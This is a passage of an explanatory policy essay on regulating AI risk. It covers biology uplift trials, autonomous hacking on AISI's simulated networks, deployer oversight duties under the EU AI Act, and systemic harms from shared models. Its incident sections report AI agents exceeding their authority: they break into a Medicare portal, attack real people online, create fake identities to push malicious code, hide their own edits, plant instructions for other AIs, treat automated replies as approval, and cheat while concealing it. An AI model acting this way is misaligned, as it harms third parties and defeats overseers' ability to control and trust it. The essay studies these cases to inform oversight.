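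According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts also listed violations of fundamental rights, but the third draft moved these to a secondary category that matters only if a developer finds such a risk. The drafters reasoned that a developer can't know everything its customers do with a general model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for those harms. This division seems sensible, because whether a hiring program discriminates depends heavily on the employer's data and decisions, whereas a model contains the same information about virology whoever licenses it.

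### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. It is a more useful measure than exam performance, because a model that answers hard questions about viruses may not help someone make one. A person can already learn a great deal with a search engine, so researchers need a comparison group that has everything except the AI.

The result also depends on who takes part. A model might help a novice a lot and an expert not at all, or it might help the expert more, because only the expert notices when the model is wrong.

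*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Both groups received four hours of training in using such models.

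The tasks imitated the main steps of reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. After practising with a pipette, participants had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of transfer, assemble two rings of DNA, and make cells produce a harmless virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. A fifth task was to measure RNA. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones in the inventory. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

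Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The groups differ by one person, so the result is no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks, and only weak evidence that it didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people in either group succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

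The AI group did slightly better on the less demanding measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The models did worst at DNA assembly, where they frequently suggested wrong sequences and reagents.

### What the 1.4-fold estimate means

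Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

Suppose 20% of novices would succeed at some task without AI. The central estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with it, and the interval implies a range from 15% to 52%.

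The interval makes a fivefold average effect very unlikely for novices using those models in that laboratory. Within that interval, AI could have lowered the success rate somewhat, had no effect, or more than doubled it. The trial provides no data on trained biologists.

The trial's result may not hold for later models, because it tested those available between June and August 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. According to Hong and colleagues, newer systems built for biology make fewer mistakes in analysing DNA sequences, which is where the participants' models failed. People may also have become better at getting useful answers out of AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It is best read as a baseline from the summer of 2025, and repeating the trial would show how later models compare.

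### Are materials and skill the real limits?

Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, because papers, textbooks and videos already explain the methods. They say attackers lack materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

The trial gives this argument considerable support. Five people completed the core tasks without AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The AI users' confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Both predictions were much too high, and the trial did not find the large benefit from AI that the panel expected.

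The trial did not test whether people could obtain the materials, because the researchers supplied them. A real attacker would have to buy equipment and reagents without attracting attention, and might find that harder than the laboratory work. Screening of DNA orders relies on attackers having to buy materials. But AI could also help them make purchases and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not measure. Participants also practised simplified versions of the steps separately, and never had to carry out a whole project.

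The sceptics' argument is weaker for a group that already has a laboratory and trained staff, because such a group has overcome the obstacles the sceptics rely on. It may still lack specialist advice on a particular problem, and a language model is much better at giving advice than at teaching hands-on laboratory skills. The sceptics are probably right about untrained individuals using mid-2025 models. No comparable trial exists for skilled teams, so the public has to rely largely on developers' conclusions about their own models.

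### Developers' biological thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for more testing and tighter security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It also judged that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

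Anthropic made both judgements itself, using a threshold it had written. The second finding is against the company's interest, which makes it easier to believe. The first is harder to assess, because a model that tests below the threshold may be safe enough, or the tests may have missed something. Hong and colleagues illustrate how difficult such judgements are, since models that beat experts on written biology tests gave novices only modest help in the lab.

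### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking is done on computers and requires no rare materials or manual skill, so a model can carry out an attack as well as give advice. Testers can therefore let a model attack a simulated network by itself and see how far it gets.

AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete the attack. Mythos Preview initially failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the model succeeded.

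Both networks are small and have no active defenders. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from an American security company. This network has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

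| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
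| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours in that headline and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had to take over the administrator's account in the research network and received no advice on how to do it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

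The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alarms, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a mistake in the router's settings let them skip that step. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises on cyberattacks, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

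*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human partner could improve the results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which have people watching for attacks.

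These tests measure what a model can do alone, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. The two measures would be nearly the same for someone who lacks the skill to break into such a network, if the model can do the whole job. An experienced team might have succeeded anyway, so the model would mainly save them time and money.

The speed of progress also makes a fixed judgement unreliable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to measure them with. The number of complete attacks also doubled between the two rows for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, without a new model release.

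### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. While preparing for models that reach the lower one, High, it explained that such a model can either develop working remote attacks on zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites.

A model reaches the higher threshold, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. It can find zero-days of all levels of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule this out for its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated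 Astra Critical, the first of the company's models to receive that rating.

OpenAI first tested Astra on the ExploitBench benchmark, where it scored 100%. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, only recently published flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it also built one attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

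Some outside evidence supports this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that also tests models for Anthropic, reports how Astra performed on tasks involving current, commercially available software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% on medium-difficulty tasks, compared with 15%. The Zero Energy result came three months after the rating and closely resembles OpenAI's second condition, except that the network was simulated.

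The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. A company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that delays its own product, though such a rating also advertises how capable the product is. OpenAI's later conclusion that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release deserves closer scrutiny, because the company judged both the danger and its own safeguards.

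### The same skill protects

Finding a flaw is the first step in both attacking a system and repairing it. Astra used two zero-days, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers so they can fix them. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test version of its research platform for flaws. It found and fixed several real problems, including an error in its cloud settings that let attackers impersonate other users.

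Banning models that can find flaws would therefore be a mistake, even if developers could remove the ability. Removing it may make models worse at ordinary programming, since OpenAI's evaluations in August found large advances in coding and hacking together. Biology has the same difficulty, because keeping cells alive and assembling DNA are everyday work in medical research.

The main difference between an attack and a security test is permission. A company may hire someone to break into its own network, and that person may send a model the same requests a criminal would. Defenders of use-based rules are right that the use makes the difference here, but a model can't tell from the request alone who has permission. The GTG-1002 hackers got help from Claude partly by posing as security testers. Someone has to check who the customer is, and only a company that controls access to the model can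 do that.

OpenAI has tried to do this by offering two levels of access to Astra. In tests designed to trick it into helping with advanced hacking, the general version refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI also has separate filters and monitoring. A small group of testers gets the full hacking abilities first, and OpenAI plans to extend them to more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

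Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security. Restricted access also helps only the defenders who have it. A hospital's security staff outside the programme, for example, would have to use weaker tools to prepare for the next open-weight models.

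## Can duties on deployers prevent loss of control?

Hackers and fraudsters ignore the duties of deployers, but organisations such as supermarket chains and hospitals usually try to comply. The EU AI Act relies on these organisations to supervise the AI they use. AI agents are harder to supervise because they can do things that neither their users nor their developers wanted. The most serious form of this problem is loss of control.

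### A person with a stop button

Article 26, as published by the European Commission, requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight, keep logs and monitor the system. The deployer must also report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, so a company that rents an agent running on the developer's servers may have few logs to keep.

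The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the matching duty for providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a "stop" button or similar control. A more autonomous system needs stronger measures, which the provider can build in or leave the deployer to set up.

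The Act's oversight duties assume that a person decides what the system does, can see what it is doing and can step in before it does harm. The supermarket's hiring program fits these assumptions because it only produces a score, and a manager can ignore a score that looks wrong before anything happens to the candidate. Suppose the chain replaces the program with an agent that reads applications, looks candidates up online, writes to their employers and books interviews. The manager can still stop the agent, but she can't unsend an email that told a candidate's current boss about the application.

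Many agents would fall outside these duties because general research and programming are not listed uses. But a legislature could extend the list, so it also matters whether the duties would work if they applied.

### Behaviour the deployer did not choose

A company that uses an agent chooses its task and tools, but the way the agent pursues the task comes largely from the developer's training, which the company usually can't examine. The company can ask the agent what it did or read its written reasoning, but neither is dependable. In July 2026 AISI reported tests for what it calls cheating, meaning that a model pursues a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning.

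Developers can do more than deployers, since they can test a model before release and retrain it. OpenAI says that, in realistic browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. OpenAI then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model fell short at staying within its authorisation and at telling users accurately what it had done. A customer who relied on the model's account of its work would have struggled to notice these failures. Article 14 can make a developer explain only the limits it knows about, and OpenAI's agents behaved in ways the company had not expected.

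### AISI's incident

AISI had a similar surprise that July. Like a deployer, it was using other companies' models, although it was testing them and has far more expertise than most businesses. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times, with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

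In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, and tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI also found that one agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and that later agents found and reused its accounts.

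The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. OpenAI says such settings do not reflect ordinary deployment, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes.

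The one-in-five figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in an office. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on what others had left, so the runs were also not independent. But the faulty prompt only partly explains the misbehavior, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. They used deception to finish the task, though nobody had told them to.

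### More than people can read

The misconduct began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it for about three days. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff had no trouble stopping the agents and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

Agents can work through the night, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. In 2025, even the spies of GTG-1002, who wanted their agent to succeed, spent only minutes reviewing hours of its work. When Anthropic searched for past breaches, it scanned its test records for signs of internet access, and the scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Anthropic had Claude read them. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed more than 800 years of full-time work.

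OpenAI is also using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A supermarket would have far fewer records to check, but also far less money and expertise. A deployer that uses AI to check AI can handle the volume of records, but it then relies on a second system whose behaviour it did not shape.

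People are also mediocre supervisors of systems that are usually right. One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea", when human judgement has its own flaws. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, but only requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of it. A clerk who is aware of the bias may still approve the four-hundredth request of the day without checking it properly.

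### The Medicare portal

An ordinary research task led to an incident in Australia. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to find information about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from a federal health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

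The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through its public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the agent viewed non-public aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept access to the server.

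| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach internally after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
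| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, and it knew about the breach for the last four weeks of that time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the response was "not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The Australian side also lost time because it initially rated the incident as low impact and took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

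This agent was looking up statistics, so the usual explanation for the other breaches, that testers had given the agents hacking tasks, does not apply to it. But this was still an internal test with reduced safeguards, so it does not establish that products on sale behave the same way.

Services Australia neither provided nor deployed the agent, so oversight duties would not have applied to it. Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The harm could be traced only because OpenAI had kept its records and eventually searched them.

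Better monitoring seems to help. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for forbidden internet contact. When an agent hacked a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the state within 48 hours. This gives some support to monitoring duties like those in Article 26, although in both cases the warning came after the break-in.

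### Trials that the model recognises

A careful deployer would test an agent before relying on it, but a test is useful only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5, both from 2025, could distinguish a test from real use when researchers asked them to, though the Opus preview showed less sign of noticing unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cases in which a model reasons about how someone will grade it. It also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

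Recognising a test could distort the results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it expects to be graded, or do things it would avoid in reality if it thinks it is in a fictional world. Before Claude's breaches, Anthropic had incorrectly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. AISI could not determine when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

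The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic put the model through a 24-hour review before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. The institute concludes that control should centre on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This favours duties that apply during use, such as those in Article 26, over rules that rely mainly on tests before release. However, a deployer such as a supermarket can monitor for warning signs only if someone tells it what they are.

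### Astra in a simulated internet

In September 2026 AISI published a safer study of the same conduct. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it in a simulation where no action could reach a live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches targets by corrupting software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

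AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. In some cases it reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission before acting, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. This may be the most useful finding for a deployer, because an agent that asks first gives a person the chance to refuse, and a company loses that chance if it lets software answer.

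AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks. In its view, the main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it. AISI cautiously concludes that the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's claim that Astra oversteps less than Sol can also be true, since OpenAI was describing browsing and office work and AISI was testing hacking. Help Net Security also covered the December tests of Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but these measured hacking skill and don't show whether the newer model stays within its instructions.

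### From overstepping to losing control

None of these incidents amounts to a lasting loss of control. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and the Medicare agent apparently kept no access to the portal. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct AISI saw "genie behavior", a fitting name for agents that pursue their assigned goal by means nobody wanted. A lasting loss of control would require a system to keep running despite its operators' efforts to stop it, for example by copying itself to computers they can't reach and obtaining the money or computing power to stay there.

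Some researchers think loss of control is unlikely. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the drive to survive and dominate is a product of evolution, which AI systems have not gone through. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert Reaction* to the Hugging Face breach, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, makes the narrower objection that the phrase "going rogue" suggests the system developed a mind or motive of its own.

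The incidents of 2026 fit Zomaya's description fairly well. They give less support to Zador and LeCun's argument, because an agent with no drive to dominate may still resist its operators simply because it can't finish its task once they switch it off. AISI's agent considered adopting a new identity after someone challenged it, apparently because it still had a hacking challenge to complete.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more practical reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations will not give important powers to a system until it has proved reliable in less important work, and that a system prone to misreading its goals would fail there first. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid AI they can't control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar engineering measures, such as monitoring, fail-safes and limited privileges.

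This argument would predict OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra after tests exposed a fault. But it depends on early failures being visible. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare breach, and a model that behaves better in trials than in use could gain trust it doesn't deserve. Still, when researchers tested four frontier models as coding assistants for one behavior the pessimists fear, sabotaging safety research, they found no confirmed case.

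Experts still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some considered it implausible, others thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. It also reported broad agreement that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, but that judgement predates all the models in this section. The recent incidents make overstepping much harder to dismiss, but they provide little basis for estimating the probability of a lasting loss of control.

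Deployers are much better placed to deal with overstepping than with loss of control. If an agent could defeat its own developer's security teams, a trained supervisor at a supermarket would be unlikely to stop it. The developer would have to detect the danger earlier. The EU addresses the risk of loss of control in its Code of Practice for models.

### Limits a deployer can set

Deployers decide what an agent can access, and this may be their most valuable power. The supermarket could let its hiring agent read applications and propose interview times, but give it no access to outside email or the open web. The agent then couldn't write to a candidate's boss, even if its training had made it inclined to. The supermarket could also give the agent its own account, separate from any employee's, and cancel it if something goes wrong.

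AISI drew similar lessons from its own incident. It wrote that good containment should not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries." It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding controls on which parts of the network an agent can use, and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

A deployer can require a person to approve any action that can't be undone before an agent takes it. The Act already has a strict version of this rule for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Applying that rule to every email an agent sends would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but it would be reasonable for payments, deletions or messages to outsiders.

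These limits reduce what an agent can do, and they can fail. OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet before the Hugging Face breach, but they got out through the server that supplied their software. AISI expects sandboxes and monitoring to become less reliable if models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions but does not expressly require them to restrict an agent's permissions, so a careful deployer may have to set stricter limits than the provider suggests.

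## Can many lawful uses add up to a harm that no rule catches?

A hiring program could do harm simply because so many employers use it, even if every employer limits it carefully, it works as its maker promised, and nobody breaks the law. Application-level rules apply to one product and one deployer at a time, so they can miss a harm that nobody can trace to a single use.

Such a harm could arise because many organisations depend on the same model, because many AI agents react to each other, or because people gradually hand over their decisions to AI. The evidence is strongest for shared dependence and weakest for the gradual handover.

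### Five employers and one hiring program

Suppose 10,000 people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer rejects 20% of them. If the employers use separate tools whose decisions are unrelated, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so about three people get no interview. If all five use the same program with the same settings, they all reject the same 2,000 people.

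An inspector who visited any one of these employers would find a 20% rejection rate in both cases. The difference appears only when someone compares all five lists.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this effect outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if rejections were independent. A result of 1 means the rejections overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, the result is 20% divided by 0.032%, or 625.

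Real hiring is less extreme, because employers often want the same skills and would reject some of the same applicants without any AI. If half of the rejected applicants were unsuitable for all five jobs, about 10% of applicants would be rejected everywhere with separate tools, and the shared program would double that to 20%. Vendors may also adapt a program to each customer, and managers may consider other information. But a few vendors dominate the market. Bommasani and colleagues cite HireVue, which in 2021 claimed 700 client companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100.

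They also tested whether systems that share only some components fail the same people. On three fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased the overlap in whom the systems failed. Results were mixed for systems built on the same general model. The overlap depended heavily on how developers adapted the model, and was consistently larger when they trained only a simple layer on top of it than when they adjusted the model itself. Two products built on the same language model will not necessarily reject the same people.

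The EU AI Act covers hiring programs, and its rules would help if the program were simply bad. The provider must check its data for bias, and each employer must oversee its own use. But a flaw that is tolerable at one employer, such as marking down people with a gap in their employment, can shut someone out of a whole line of work when every employer shares it. The provider is the only company that knows all five customers, but the duties described earlier do not require it to count the people all five reject.

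### When a more accurate program leads to worse hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do damage even without such a shock, including to the employers who use the algorithm.

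In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the pool contains one outstanding candidate. Each firm's recruiter spots her 50% of the time, and the shared program spots her 70% of the time. If both firms rely on their recruiters, at least one firm finds her 75% of the time, because the second recruiter may notice what the first one missed. If both use the program, they find her only 70% of the time, because the second firm gets the same list as the first.

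Each firm still has a reason to use the program. If its rival uses the program, a firm has a 35% chance of hiring her with the program and a 32.5% chance with its own recruiter. If the rival uses a recruiter, the firm's chances are 52.5% with the program and 37.5% with its own recruiter. Both firms therefore choose the program and have a 35% chance each, although they would have had 37.5% each if both had kept their recruiters.

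Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than that list's second choice. Second, a firm must do better when its competitor ranks candidates less accurately. Then, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would hire better people without it.

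The theorem shows only that such an algorithm exists, not that most hiring software has this effect. In the invented example, a program that spotted the candidate 80% of the time would do better than the two recruiters. A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), calculates the largest possible loss in its own model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". It leaves other models of monoculture for future work.

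The loss to employers therefore looks modest, but that doesn't help the 2,000 people whom every employer rejects. A measure of overall welfare can stay high even when the same people lose every time.

Banks could share a mistake in the same way. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could make many firms misjudge the same risks, and so misprice credit and lend to the wrong borrowers. If most banks had the same poor model, their losses could come at the same time.

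### Agents that react to each other

AI agents can also cause trouble together when they run on different models and each does its job. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, as when two self-driving cars each wait for the other to move. Agents with different goals may get into a conflict that leaves everyone worse off. And agents may cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

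Financial markets provide the best-known case of automated systems reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Automated traders had entered a feedback loop, in which each one's trades changed the prices the others were responding to. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

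Those programs were much simpler than today's AI agents, so the crash is evidence about fast automated trading in general. Hammond and colleagues think the danger could grow if a handful of frontier models make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look independent. Because they depend on the same few models, the agents might all try to sell at once.

The Bank of England has a similar concern, that advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations to study the problem, focusing on "herding". The Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that its approach was "wait-and-see". The danger is plausible, but the Bank has not reported a crash caused by modern AI agents.

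Testing each agent separately may not reveal these failures. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Models that each pass a safety test could also do something dangerous together, for instance if someone splits a cyberattack into harmless-looking steps and gives each model one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face pooled their work too, but they all belonged to OpenAI, which could have tested them as a group. Nobody has the same access to agents that belong to hundreds of competing companies, and Hammond and colleagues note that commercial secrecy could prevent joint tests.

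It may also be hard to hold anyone liable. A court usually asks whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. If no developer or user could reasonably have expected the combined result, perhaps nobody was careless. Existing law can divide responsibility among several parties, but only after a court finds each of them responsible for something.

Much of this remains theoretical. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on unstable interactions has used small, abstract games with simple learning programs. As of February 2025, they knew of no frontier systems that had shown the chaotic behaviour some of these games produce.

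### Losing influence without a takeover

The handover of decisions to AI would be slower and much harder to notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
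2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because these institutions need human workers. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders.
3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and people who lose their wages have less to spend.
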